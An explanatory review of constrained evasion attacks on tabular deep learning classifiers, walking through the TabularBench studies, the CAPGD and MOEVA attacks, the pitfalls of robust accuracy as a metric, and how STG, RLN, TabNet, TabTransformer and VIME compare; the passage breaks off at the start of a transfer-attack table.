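# How tabular deep learning architectures compare in robustness to constrained attacks

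## Attacks on tabular models that must obey feature rules

Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet. Each row describes one thing, such as a loan application, a web address or a patient in intensive care, and each column records one feature of it. A classifier takes a row and returns a label, such as "accept" or "reject" for a loan application, or "legitimate" or "phishing" for a web address. For years the best classifiers for tabular data were ensembles of decision trees, but several neural networks designed for it now perform about as well.

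An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time to make a trained model give the wrong label, without altering the model or its training data. Research on these attacks began mostly with images, where nearly any small change to the pixels leaves a valid picture. In tabular data, a small change can produce a row that fools the model but could not come from a real person, such as an application that lists more open credit accounts than total accounts.

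An invented applicant asks for $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month. By the usual loan formula, her monthly instalment is $332.14. She has 20 credit accounts, 8 of them open, and the model rejects her application. An attack succeeds if small changes to these figures turn the rejection into an acceptance and still leave a possible application.

### Which rows are valid

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) provides a general way to write down the rules that a valid row must satisfy. These feature constraints come in four kinds.

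Mutability constraints determine which features an attacker can change at all. In the loan data that runs through this research, which comes from the American lender Lending Club, 19 features are under the lender's control, and the researchers treat them as immutable. Bounds give each feature a minimum and a maximum; for the loan data these are simply the extremes in the training set. Types separate continuous values from whole numbers and categories, so 8.4 open accounts is not a valid entry. Relations tie features to one another. Open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, the term must be 36 or 60 months, and the instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the term T:

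I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

If the applicant cuts her request to $9,000, the instalment has to fall to $298.93. A row with the new amount and the old instalment breaks the rule.

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes a monitoring system that checks incoming rows, quarantines any that violate a constraint and returns a rejection. An applicant who was already rejected therefore gains nothing by submitting an invalid row, and the experiments count such a row as a failed attack.

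In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues attacked a loan-scoring network with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack from image research. When they ignored the feature rules, PGD fooled the network on 22.2% of applications, but none of the altered applications was valid. They then passed PGD's output to a mathematical solver to search for a valid row nearby. The solver found one for 2.43% of the applications, and the network classified all of those correctly.

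The scores depend on these rules, which people write. The documentation of TabularBench, the software that accompanies the 2024 benchmark, shows users how to replace the rule on loan terms with one that also allows 48 months. A missing rule makes a model look weaker than it is, because an attack can then succeed with impossible rows. A rule that is too strict makes the model look stronger than it is, and bounds taken from the training data can be too strict because they exclude any genuine applicant more extreme than those in that data.

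### The attacker's problem

Write x for the original row, y for its correct label, H for the classifier and Ω for the set of constraints. The attacker looks for a change δ that meets these conditions together:

- H(x + δ) ≠ y, so the label flips;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the new row stays close to the old one;
- x + δ satisfies every constraint in Ω.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance allowed between the original row and the attacker's altered row. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and set ε to 0.5.

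Changes in dollars and months can only be combined on a common scale, so the 2021 framework scales every feature from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.5 then lets one feature move by half its range, or 25 features by a tenth of their range each. It would not let the applicant switch from 36 to 60 months if those two values are the ends of the scale, because that switch is a distance of 1.

Simonetto and colleagues limited the distance because staff who check applications by hand could catch conspicuous changes, but it is unclear what their limit of 0.5 would mean to a loan officer. They noted that nobody had tested the competing distance measures against human judgement, and chose Euclidean distance because it was the most established.

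### From rule to penalty

A search works better when it can measure how badly a row breaks a rule, not just whether it does. The 2021 framework therefore turns each relation into a penalty that is zero when the row satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For the accounts rule, the penalty is max(0, open accounts − total accounts). The applicant really has 8 open accounts and 20 in total, so her penalty is max(0, 8 − 20) = 0. If an attack raises her open accounts to 23 and leaves the total at 20, the penalty is 3.

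| Rule | Penalty | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Open accounts ≤ total accounts | max(0, open − total) | 23 open, 20 in total: 3 |
| Term is 36 or 60 months | min(abs(term − 36), abs(term − 60)) | 40 months: 4 |
| Instalment equals the loan formula | abs(instalment − formula) | $332.14 on a $9,000 loan: 33.21 |

Penalties for separate rules add up. A row with 23 open accounts out of 20 total and a term of 40 months has a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7 from those two rules.

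### CAPGD: following the gradient

Constrained Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent (CAPGD) is a fast attack that works from the model's gradient. The gradient gives, for each feature, the rate at which the model's error grows as that feature rises. CAPGD tries to maximise

L(x) = ℓ(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

where h(x) is the model's score for the row, ℓ is the loss (the size of the model's error on the correct label y) and the sum runs over the constraints ω in Ω. The direction of each step is thus the loss gradient minus the penalty gradient.

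Suppose the attack has reached 21 open accounts out of 20 total, and one more open account would raise the loss by 0.4 and the penalty by 1. The net slope is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the next step lowers the number of open accounts. The penalty has a slope of −1 in total accounts, so if the loss does not depend on that feature, the net slope is +1 and the step raises it. At 8 open accounts the penalty is flat, so the attack follows the loss alone.

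CAPGD multiplies this gradient by a step size and adds the result to the row. If the new row lies outside the budget, a projection brings it back within the budget. For example, if the new row is at a distance of 0.8 and ε = 0.5, the projection multiplies every change by 0.625. The attack then combines 75% of the new move with 25% of the previous one and projects again.

The last step, repair, handles rules that set one feature equal to a formula. It computes the formula and overwrites the feature. In a toy example from TabularBench, the first feature must equal the sum of the other two, so repair turns the row (0, 1, 2) into (3, 1, 2). For the applicant, it would reset the instalment to $298.93 once the loan amount had dropped to $9,000. The penalty still handles inequalities such as the accounts rule. Simonetto and colleagues note in the final version of their attack paper that repair can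 also push a row over the budget, so the attack has to correct the distance afterwards.

CAPGD is "adaptive" because it adjusts its step size, which starts at twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if L rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint, or if the best value of L so far has stopped improving at the current step size. By default, it runs ten iterations from two starting points, the original row and a random point within the budget.

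### MOEVA: searching without the gradient

MOEVA, which dates from the 2021 framework, is a genetic algorithm: it breeds candidate rows over many generations and keeps the best. It needs only the probability that the model returns for each row. The search tries to make three numbers small together:

- the probability of the correct label, here rejection;
- the distance from the original row;
- the total penalty.

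The first generation consists of copies of the original row, which satisfies the constraints because it describes a real case. MOEVA then combines pairs of rows, so that each child takes some feature values from each parent, and randomly alters the child's changeable features within their bounds. It prioritizes keeping rows that no other row beats on all three objectives.

For example, a valid application with a rejection probability of 0.45 at a distance of 0.4 ranks ahead of a valid one with a probability of 0.48 at a distance of 0.45. It does not rank ahead of one with a probability of 0.30 at a distance of 0.6, which is over the budget but may have useful descendants. If the model rejects at 0.5 and above, the first application is already a successful attack.

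The attack is slow because a default run has 100 generations of 100 children each, or about 10,000 model predictions for a single loan application.

### CAA: one attack after the other

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA on the rows CAPGD failed to flip. It skips rows the model already misclassifies, and it records a success only after checking the label, distance and constraints.

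Before any attack, one loan model tested by Simonetto and colleagues rejected 695 of every 1,000 applications that it should have rejected. It rejected 271 after CAPGD and 79 after the full CAA. Its robust accuracy under CAA, the share of rows in the attacked class that it still labels correctly after the attack, was therefore 7.9%. CAA saves time by running the faster CAPGD first. On this model it took 83 seconds, compared with 124 for MOEVA and 5 for CAPGD.

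Each success proves that a row can stay within the budget, obey the stated rules and still fool the model. A failure is weaker evidence, because it means only that CAPGD and MOEVA found no such row in the iterations they had. A longer or different search might still find one.

CAA also assumes a well-informed attacker. CAPGD requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal weights, and both CAPGD and MOEVA use the list of constraints. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) also describes attackers with less access. An attacker with query access can submit rows and observe the model's outputs, which is enough to run MOEVA if those outputs include probabilities. An attacker with no access to the target can use a transfer attack, which involves building a substitute model, attacking it, and submitting the resulting rows to the target. A loan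 applicant is probably closer to these attackers, and may not even know which features the lender computes internally. White-box scores are therefore best read as stress test results, not as estimates of how often applicants would succeed.

### Where the comparisons come from

Before 2023, no one had compared neural architectures for tabular data under constrained attacks, and few suitable tools existed. Simonetto and colleagues reviewed earlier tabular attacks and found that some handled only continuous features and others only categorical ones. Of the attacks they listed, only MOEVA and CPGD, the predecessor of CAPGD, supported relations between features. Other attacks were built for a single domain, such as the one Chernikova and Oprea published in 2019 against botnet detectors, but Simonetto and colleagues judged its code too specific to reuse elsewhere. Their own 2021 experiments covered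 random forests and one plain type of neural network, but no specialised architectures. Researchers also had less reason to test neural networks on tabular data because decision trees had long performed better on it.

The 2023 preprint made a start with three architectures and three datasets. Most of the evidence now comes from three later studies:

- The CAA paper appeared in June 2024 and covers five architectures on four datasets, with ordinary training (on unaltered rows) and adversarial training (on rows that an attack has altered against the current model).
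- TabularBench followed in August 2024. It added a malware dataset and tested whether synthetic or recombined training rows help, for a total of more than 200 models.
- Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, turned to transformers pretrained on many synthetic tables, which classify new rows from labelled examples supplied as context. They also attacked TabularBench's models again.

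These studies are not independent. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy wrote both 2024 papers and co-wrote the 2025 study with four others, and it comes from the same group in Luxembourg. The three studies share an attack, a set of datasets and the hand-written constraints that go with them. The two 2024 papers report identical robust accuracies for the five loan models after ordinary training, and Djilani and colleagues reused TabularBench's models and settings for the conventional architectures. Agreement between the three is therefore weak evidence that another team, with its own models and rules, would get the same ranking.

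## How robust accuracy is measured and what it hides

Most comparisons between architectures depend on TabularBench's choice of data and its main metric, robust accuracy. This metric is calculated only on rows from one class, so a model can score 100% by assigning every row to that class.

### Five datasets and 70 models for each

Simonetto and colleagues wanted public data from real applications, with two possible labels and known relations between features. After an extensive review they found only five datasets that qualified.

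| Dataset | What a row describes | Class under attack | Rows | Features | Constraints | Class balance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | Network traffic | Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 99.3 / 0.7 |
| LCLD | A loan | Charged-off loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 80 / 20 |
| Malware | A program file | Malicious programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | 45.5 / 54.5 |
| URL | A web address | Phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50 / 50 |
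| WIDS | A patient in intensive care | Patients who died | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 91.4 / 8.6 |

LCLD is the Lending Club data. It contains only loans that Lending Club approved, not applications it turned down, according to TabularBench's *Datasets* page. The label records whether the borrower repaid the loan or the lender charged it off (wrote it off as a loss), so a model that "rejects" an application is predicting a charge-off. Simonetto and colleagues prepared the features themselves because many versions of the dataset leak information that makes the prediction trivial. They removed everything a lender would not know at the time of the request. They report 28 features and 9 constraints in their summary, but 47 and 10 in their appendix. The extra features probably come from one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, but they do not explain the tenth constraint.

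The number of constraints is a poor guide to how much they restrict an attacker. Half of the URL rules are simple inequalities, such as a hostname being no longer than the whole address, and the rest are conditions, such as an address that contains "http" also having to contain a slash. In CTU, an attacker can change 432 of the 756 features but cannot reduce the number of connections, and no packet may exceed 1,500 bytes. Malware has only seven constraints, but each involves most of its 24,222 features.

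In WIDS, the attack tries to change a prediction of death to one of survival. The paper's dataset summary lists "expected survival" as the output to flip, but its appendix specifies patients who did not survive, and the published recall and precision fit the appendix.

The design has 70 models per dataset, combining five architectures (TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME) with seven augmentation settings and either ordinary or adversarial training. The augmentation settings are no extra rows, Cutmix, which recombines real rows, and five generators of synthetic rows (WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE). The detailed robustness results cover 270 models, with 70 each for LCLD, URL and WIDS and 60 for CTU, where the GOGGLE models are missing. The software described on TabularBench's *Models* page can also train a plain multilayer network, but the paper reports no scores for one, so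 its results cannot show whether specialised architectures withstand attacks better than a plain network.

Every model faces the same CAA attack, with a Euclidean (L2) distance budget of 0.5. The paper reports an average over five random seeds. Clean recall is identical across seeds, so the seeds apparently changed the attack but not the training. The standard deviation of robust accuracy is usually below one percentage point and never exceeds 4.9, but it does not measure how much a score would change if someone retrained the model.

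At least one published score also looks like a copying error. The paper's summary table gives both STG and VIME a robust accuracy of 50.3% on WIDS after ordinary training, while the detailed results also give VIME 50.3% but give STG 63.8%. STG ranks first on WIDS if its score is 63.8%, just ahead of RLN at 60.9%, but ties with VIME for second if its score is 50.3%.

### Why Malware drops out

On Malware, none of the ten models without augmentation loses more than two percentage points to the attack. The lowest robust accuracy, 92% for the adversarially trained VIME, equals that model's clean recall. Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust and leave Malware out of their tests of augmentation, since a defence could improve robustness very little there.

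The scores would be the same if CAA were bad at searching 24,222 features under constraints that involve most of them. Either way, the Malware scores don't distinguish the architectures, so the comparison depends on the other four datasets.

### What the score counts

TabularBench attacks only the class that Simonetto and colleagues consider critical, such as phishing addresses or charged-off loans. A row in that class counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly before the attack and CAA fails to flip the prediction, so rows the model already gets wrong count as errors.

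The "accuracy" in these tables is therefore recall, the share of the critical class that the model identifies correctly. It does not count errors on the other class, such as rejecting good borrowers.

Suppose the critical class has N rows, and the model catches C of them before the attack and R after it. Clean recall is C/N and robust accuracy is R/N. The survival rate, R/C, is the share of correct detections that the attack fails to overturn. It follows that

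robust accuracy = clean recall × survival rate

Dividing one of Simonetto and colleagues' columns by the other gives the survival rates, which they do not report. The models adversarially trained on LCLD without augmentation show why the split is useful. The counts are per 1,000 charged-off loans.

| Model | Caught before the attack | Caught after the attack | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 739 | 703 | 95% |
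| RLN | 695 | 630 | 91% |
| STG | 156 | 121 | 78% |
| VIME | 655 | 104 | 16% |
| TabNet | 0 | 0 | undefined |

STG and VIME have similar robust accuracies, 12.1% and 10.4%, for different reasons. STG misses 844 of the 1,000 bad loans without an attack, and CAA makes it miss only 35 more. VIME misses 345 without an attack, and CAA makes it miss another 551. A lender that used STG would lose money mainly to ordinary borrowers who default, while one that used VIME would be exposed to anyone able to mount the attack. These problems need different remedies, but the lenders couldn't tell them apart from robust accuracy alone.

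TabNet's robust accuracy is zero because it catches no bad loans even without an attack, so the score is not evidence that attacks work on it.

Survival rates can also mislead when recall is low. STG's 78% covers only the 15.6% of bad loans it caught, which may be the most obvious ones. The paper's table of clean performance gives STG a slightly higher recall, 17.2%, probably because the attacks ran on a sample of the test rows.

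### What it leaves out: false alarms

TabTransformer has the best robust accuracy in the LCLD table, but it also rejects many good borrowers. Its precision, the share of its rejections that were bad loans, is 29.3%. About 200 of every 1,000 typical applications end in a charge-off. Based on that rate and each model's precision and recall, TabTransformer would reject an estimated 148 of the bad loans and 358 of the good ones, while STG would reject only about 35 bad ones and 46 good ones.

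Most classifiers can trade one kind of error for the other by moving a threshold. Suppose a model rejects any loan application with an estimated risk of 0.5 or more. A bad loan has an estimated risk of 0.6, and an attack lowers the estimate to 0.45, so the model accepts it. If the lender lowers the threshold to 0.4, the same attack fails. This raises robust accuracy without changing the model's risk estimates, but the model also rejects more good borrowers, which robust accuracy does not measure.

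A model that flags every row has 100% clean recall and 100% robust accuracy, because no change to a row can flip the model's prediction. About 9% of the patients in the WIDS test data died, so a model that predicts death for everyone catches every death but is wrong about the other 91% of patients.

Several models in TabularBench behave this way. Seven of the 14 TabNet models on WIDS have a robust accuracy of 100%, and all seven have a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0. MCC measures the quality of a classifier using both kinds of error:

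MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of rows the model correctly flags, TN the number it correctly passes, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1. A model that flags every patient passes none, so TN and FN are both 0. The numerator and denominator are then both 0, and the MCC is 0 by convention.

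Of the 70 WIDS models, the 11 with the highest robust accuracy all have an MCC of 0, which means they can't tell the two classes apart. Among the models that can, the highest robust accuracy is 73.8%, from an adversarially trained STG with CTGAN rows, and its MCC is only 0.293.

A collapsed model, which gives nearly every row the same label, can also rank at the bottom. On LCLD, the adversarially trained TabNet with GOGGLE rows rejects every application and has a robust accuracy of 100%. With WGAN rows instead, it accepts essentially every application and has a robust accuracy of 0%. Both models have an MCC of 0 and are useless to a lender. Ordinary accuracy would not reveal the second model's collapse either, because about 80% of borrowers repay and so the model is correct on 79.9% of applications.

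### Some collapsed models still rank rows well

Simonetto and colleagues tuned their models to maximise AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For WIDS, AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC is convenient for unbalanced data because it does not depend on the classification threshold, but for the same reason a model can have a good AUC even if its threshold puts every patient in the same class.

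That seems to have happened to many of the TabNets. The adversarially trained TabNet with CTGAN rows predicts death for every WIDS patient, but its AUC is 0.863, compared with 0.870 for the ordinary TabNet, so it still ranks patients by risk about as well. VIME with CTGAN rows also predicts death for every patient, but its AUC is 0.482, so it has no useful ranking to recover.

A better threshold might make such a TabNet a useful classifier, but it could also make it more vulnerable to attack. The adversarially trained TabNet with Cutmix rows has an AUC of 0.859 but flags every real patient. For 62.6% of the patients who died, CAA still found an altered row that the model did not flag.

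The paper discloses the problem by publishing MCC and precision for these models in an appendix, and Simonetto and colleagues say that they left collapsed cases out of their main figures. They describe such cases as few, but a count from their table gives 42 of the 270 models with an MCC below 0.05, 33 of them TabNets.

Some of them remain in the summary table of models without augmentation. There, the adversarially trained TabNet has the highest clean "accuracy" on WIDS, 98.4%, but its accuracy in the usual sense, over all patients, is 10.4%. Wizwand's *SOTA Tabular Classification benchmarks and papers with code*, a web page that collects record results, lists TabNet as the best method on WIDS with a "Clean Accuracy" of 98.4, which is almost certainly this model's recall.

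### How the leaderboard ranks models

TabularBench also has a public leaderboard. The paper includes a June 2024 screenshot of its STG models on CTU, sorted by robust accuracy. The top entry, which combines adversarial training with rows generated by TVAE, has a robust accuracy of 98.3% but a precision of 0.013 and an MCC of 0.07.

Those figures imply that the model flags 57% of all traffic, catching 400 of the 407 botnet rows in the test data and raising about 31,000 false alarms. The second and third models have precisions of 0.06 and 0.09. The ordinary STG model without extra rows catches 388 botnet rows with only seven false alarms, but it ranks fifth, with a robust accuracy of 95.3%. A security team would probably prefer it to any of the top three.

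The leaderboard shows precision, recall, AUC and MCC in separate columns, so a careful reader can spot the problem. It is harder to spot for someone who runs the benchmark from the TabularBench software package, because the example in its instructions returns only clean accuracy and robust accuracy.

TabularBench accepts models from outside contributors, which its maintainers test before adding. Its documentation still lists the same five datasets and five architectures as in 2024. The change log on its *How to contribute?* page lists an "adaptive robustness score" added in January 2025 and further distance measures added in March 2025. It does not define the new score, so it is unclear whether the score penalises false alarms.

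### Scores against attacks that ignore the rules

The leaderboard has two columns for attacked models. "ADV+CTR" is the robust accuracy described so far, in which the attack takes the constraints into account. "ADV" is the score against an attack that ignores them. ADV scores are usually higher, even though an attacker with fewer restrictions might be expected to do more damage.

RLN on LCLD is the clearest case. After ordinary training, it catches 68.3% of the charged-off loans. Its robust accuracy is still 68.3% under the unconstrained attack but 0.0% under the constrained one. The unconstrained attack may well find rows that RLN misclassifies, but those rows violate the constraints and so count as failed attacks. The robust accuracy of 68.3% is therefore just RLN's clean recall.

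Every LCLD model in the benchmark likewise has an unconstrained score within 0.1 percentage points of its clean recall. This is likely because almost any change to the amount, rate or term breaks the instalment formula.

On URL, where the rules are looser, the unconstrained attack sometimes produces valid rows and the two scores carry different information. They also rank the architectures differently. These are the models after ordinary training, without augmentation:

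| Model | Robust accuracy, unconstrained attack | Robust accuracy, constrained attack |
|---|---|---|
| RLN | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 29.9% | 11.0% |

RLN falls from first place to fourth, TabTransformer falls from second place to last, and STG rises from third to first. A company that chose its phishing detector by the unconstrained column would pick RLN, and an attacker who kept within the constraints could then get about nine in ten phishing addresses past it.

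The gap nearly closes after adversarial training on URL. RLN then scores 56.6% against the unconstrained attack and 56.2% against the constrained one, and TabTransformer scores 57.8% and 56.7%. On WIDS, the two scores are correlated across models even after ordinary training (0.62), and more strongly after adversarial training (0.91). Simonetto and colleagues nevertheless conclude that unconstrained attacks are not a reliable test, and the URL and LCLD results support them. The unconstrained score is sometimes close to the constrained one, but finding out when requires running the constrained attack as well.

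## How the architectures work and how they fare after ordinary training

After ordinary training, the benchmark's five neural networks classify clean rows almost equally well, but their accuracy under CAA differs widely. Each cell below gives a model's clean AUC and then its robust accuracy, from the detailed results of Simonetto and colleagues. These models were trained without synthetic or recombined rows.

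| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS | CTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 0.709 / 53.6% | 0.973 / 58.0% | 0.866 / 63.8% | 0.988 / 95.3% |
| TabTransformer | 0.717 / 7.9% | 0.981 / 8.9% | 0.874 / 45.9% | 0.979 / 95.3% |
| VIME | 0.714 / 2.4% | 0.974 / 49.5% | 0.865 / 50.3% | 0.987 / 40.8% |
| TabNet | 0.722 / 0.4% | 0.986 / 11.0% | 0.870 / 5.3% | 0.996 / 0.0% |
| RLN | 0.719 / 0.0% | 0.984 / 10.8% | 0.869 / 60.9% | 0.991 / 94.0% |

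On every dataset, the best and worst AUC are within 0.017 of each other, while the best and worst robust accuracy are at least 49 points apart. Clean recall is also similar, so the gaps in robust accuracy come from the attack. Before the attack on LCLD, STG catches 66.4% of the bad loans and TabTransformer catches 69.5%. By calculation, STG still catches 81% of the loans it caught before, while TabTransformer still catches only 11%.

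Choosing a model by AUC would tend to result in poor robustness. TabNet has the highest AUC on LCLD, URL and CTU, yet CAA overturns at least 88% of its correct detections on every dataset. STG has the lowest AUC but the highest robust accuracy on LCLD and URL. However, five models per dataset are too few to establish a trade-off between AUC and robustness.

STG's 63.8% on WIDS appears as 50.3% in the benchmark's summary table and in the version of TabularBench published at NeurIPS. However, the CAA paper by Simonetto and colleagues also reports 63.8%, and Djilani and colleagues got 63.6% when they attacked the model again in 2025. STG therefore almost certainly leads on WIDS, though narrowly.

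The 2025 attack covered all five networks on LCLD, URL and WIDS, and each of the 15 scores was within 2.4 points of the original score. The attack is therefore repeatable, at least on the same trained models.

The usual grouping of these networks does not predict their robustness. Simonetto and colleagues class RLN and STG as regularisation methods, which keep a network from fitting noise, but STG is the most robust network on LCLD and RLN the least. They class TabTransformer and TabNet as transformers, but on CTU the attack leaves TabTransformer's accuracy unchanged and reduces TabNet's to zero. The explanation for these differences has to come from the details of each design.

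### MLP: the plain network

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes a row through layers of weighted sums. Simonetto and colleagues trained one on the loan data, with 47 inputs and hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. Each of the 64 units in the first layer multiplies every input by a separate weight and adds the results. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, typically one that replaces negative values with zero, to produce its output. The 64 outputs feed the next 32 units, those feed the last 16, and a final unit turns the last 16 outputs into a probability that the borrower will default.

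Every input reaches every unit in the first layer. If the applicant from the earlier example lowers her loan amount, the change spreads through the whole network, and an attacker can use the gradient to see how the change affects the final score.

The lack of a CAA score for a plain MLP makes the other scores harder to interpret. RLN is an MLP with a special penalty on its weights, and STG is an MLP with gates in front of it. On URL, RLN scores 10.8% and STG 58.0%. If a plain MLP scored about 11%, the gates would plausibly explain STG's robustness. If it scored about 58%, the gates would be irrelevant, and the question would be why RLN's penalty lowers robustness.

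The test would be cheap: in the timings that Simonetto and colleagues published, CAA never took much more than three minutes on a model.

### RLN: a separate penalty for each weight

Many networks are trained with a penalty on large weights, usually of the same strength across the whole network. This suits images, where every input is a pixel, better than tables, where one column may be decisive and another useless. Regularization Learning Networks (RLN), which Shavitt and Segal introduced in 2018, use a separate penalty for each weight.

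RLN learns its penalties during training, because there are thousands of them, too many to tune by hand. After each training step, it calculates how a slightly larger or smaller penalty on a given weight would have changed the loss on the next batch of rows, which Shavitt and Segal call the counterfactual loss. It then moves the penalty in the direction that would have reduced that loss. Many weights shrink to zero, leaving a very sparse network. At prediction time, a row passes through the network as it would through any MLP.

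Simonetto and colleagues note that the penalties are meant to make the network less sensitive, but they do not protect it on LCLD. CAPGD alone, which took about a second, cut the share of bad loans that RLN caught from 68.3% to 0.2%, and MOEVA reduced it to zero. On URL, CAPGD cut RLN's detection rate from 94.4% to 12.6%.

On WIDS, the same design scores 77.5% without an attack and 60.9% under attack, and the latter is almost as high as STG's. On CTU, its score drops only from 97.8% to 94.0% when MOEVA searches for 100 generations, but it falls below 40% with 200.

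### STG: gates that switch features off

Stochastic gates (STG), from a 2020 paper by Yamada and colleagues, put a gate in front of each input of an ordinary network. The gate multiplies its feature by a number z between 0 and 1. During training,

z = max(0, min(1, μ + noise))

where μ is a number that the network learns for that feature and the noise is random. Training minimises the usual loss plus a second term, λ × Σ P(z > 0), which is the expected number of open gates times a constant λ. A feature has to reduce the loss by enough to pay for its gate. Once training ends, the noise goes and each gate stays fixed at max(0, min(1, μ)).

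Suppose the gate on the loan amount has μ = 0.3. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, it is open in about 73% of training passes. At prediction time, the gate multiplies the scaled loan amount by 0.3, so an amount of 0.25 enters the network as 0.075, and lowering the amount by 0.1 changes the network's input by only 0.03. If μ is −0.2, the gate is shut at prediction time, and changing the loan amount has no direct effect on the score.

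A gate is certain to remove a feature only if it is fully closed. A partly open gate protects less than it appears to, because later layers can compensate with larger weights.

STG has the highest robust accuracy on LCLD, URL and WIDS, and ties for the highest on CTU. Its lead is largest on LCLD, where it still catches 53.6% of the bad loans after CAA, while every other network catches less than 8%.

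### TabTransformer: attention for categories only

TabTransformer (Huang and colleagues, 2020) applies self-attention only to categorical features. It turns each one, such as the purpose of a loan, into a vector of numbers. Several layers of self-attention then replace each vector with a weighted mix of all of them, with weights that depend on the row, so the vector for "home improvement" can differ between a homeowner and a tenant. The model then adds the continuous features, such as the loan amount, to the list of resulting vectors, and an MLP turns the combined list into a prediction.

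TabTransformer applies attention only to categorical features, so the more continuous features a table has, the closer the model comes to a plain MLP. This makes it hard to tell how much its scores reflect attention, and the papers do not separate the effect of the features that go through attention from the effect of those that skip it.

Huang and colleagues claimed that the vectors make the model more robust to noisy inputs. Robustness to noise doesn't imply robustness to attacks, because random noise rarely shifts an input in the few directions in which a model is weak, and an attack searches for those directions. CAA leaves TabTransformer with 7.9% accuracy on LCLD and 8.9% on URL, its two worst results. On URL, CAPGD, one of CAA's two parts, lowers accuracy to 10.9% by itself. On LCLD, CAPGD lowers it only to 27.1%, while MOEVA, the other part, lowers it to 10.7% without using gradients.

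On CTU, the attack does not reduce TabTransformer's performance. Before the attack, the model detects 388 of the 407 botnet rows in the test data and raises seven false alarms, the same counts as STG. The two networks probably flag the same rows, perhaps by relying on features that the attacker cannot change. Of the 756 features in CTU, 324 are immutable. If so, the result reflects the dataset more than either architecture.

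### TabNet: choosing features step by step

TabNet (Arik and Pfister, 2021) also selects features, but it does so separately for each row, in several steps. At each step, it calculates a mask, a set of numbers that add up to 1 and are mostly zero. For one applicant, the first mask might put 0.7 on the interest rate and 0.3 on the loan amount. The network multiplies the features by the mask and passes the result through a block of layers. Part of the output contributes to the final decision, and part is used to calculate the next mask. A setting called γ controls how freely later steps can reuse features from earlier steps.

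STG's gates are the same for every applicant, so an attacker cannot open or close them by changing an application. TabNet's masks depend on the row, so changing one feature can alter how much weight the others get. An attacker might be able to make TabNet give less weight to the features that indicate a bad loan. This could help explain why TabNet does so badly, but none of these papers reports what happens to the masks during an attack.

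It does worse than any other network on WIDS, where CAPGD alone lowers it from 79.7% to 10.2% and the full CAA lowers it to 5.3%. With half the usual budget, CAA still lowers it to 29.4%, while the other four networks stay above 61%.

On CTU, CAPGD flips none of TabNet's detections, while MOEVA flips all of them, even at half the budget. A test that relied on gradients would have put TabNet's robust accuracy at 96.1%, the second-highest score on that dataset, but it is actually zero.

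### VIME: learning to restore altered values

VIME (Yoon and colleagues, 2020) trains in two stages, the first of which needs no labels. In that stage, it replaces randomly chosen entries in a row with values from the same columns of other rows. An encoder then turns the altered row into a list of numbers, and is trained so that these numbers help predict which entries were replaced and what the original values were.

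In the second stage, a predictor learns to classify rows from the encoder's output. VIME also makes several altered copies of a row and penalises the predictor if its predictions for them differ. At prediction time, a new row goes unaltered through the encoder and then the predictor.

The network resists attacks fairly well on URL but poorly on LCLD, although its training to ignore altered entries might be expected to help on both. It scores 49.5% on URL, second only to STG, and 2.4% on LCLD, where CAPGD causes nearly all of the drop.

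The feature rules may account for some of the difference. VIME replaces each value independently. If it swaps in another borrower's instalment, the row no longer fits the loan formula, so much of VIME's training is on loans that could not exist. CAA's rows satisfy the formula. URL has no comparable equation, so more of VIME's altered rows there are presumably valid. Training VIME only on valid alterations would test this explanation, but Simonetto and colleagues did not try it.

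### What could explain STG's lead

A lower threshold for rejection flags more rows, which raises robust accuracy but also causes more false alarms. This does not explain STG's robustness on LCLD, where the clean results in Djilani and colleagues give it a precision of 31.7%, against 31.8% for RLN, and slightly lower recall. It may partly explain STG's robustness on URL, where STG wrongly flags about 95 of every 1,000 legitimate addresses and RLN about 55, as calculated from precision and recall. No one has attacked RLN with its threshold lowered to match STG's false alarm rate.

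The attack may also fail on STG because of gradient masking, which makes a model look more robust than it is. Some models have flat or misleading gradients, so a gradient attack fails to find nearby rows that the model would misclassify.

Attacks that do not use STG's gradient are a good test of that. Simonetto and colleagues ran two, MOEVA on its own and an older search attack called BF*. On LCLD, STG kept 55.5% under CAPGD, 55.4% under MOEVA and 53.0% under BF*, so three quite different methods gave about the same result. On URL, it kept 72.6% under CAPGD but only 58.2% under MOEVA, so following STG's gradient misses many successful attacks there. CAA's score already accounts for this because CAA includes MOEVA.

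Transfer attacks provide another test. If STG were as weak as the other networks behind a misleading gradient, rows designed to fool those networks should often fool STG as well. Djilani and colleagues took the rows that CAA had produced against each model and submitted them to the others. These are the results on LCLD for rows aimed at RLN and VIME, which fooled the other networks most often:

| Model that receives the rows | Before any attack | Rows aimed at RLN | Rows aimed at VIME |
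|---|---|---|---|
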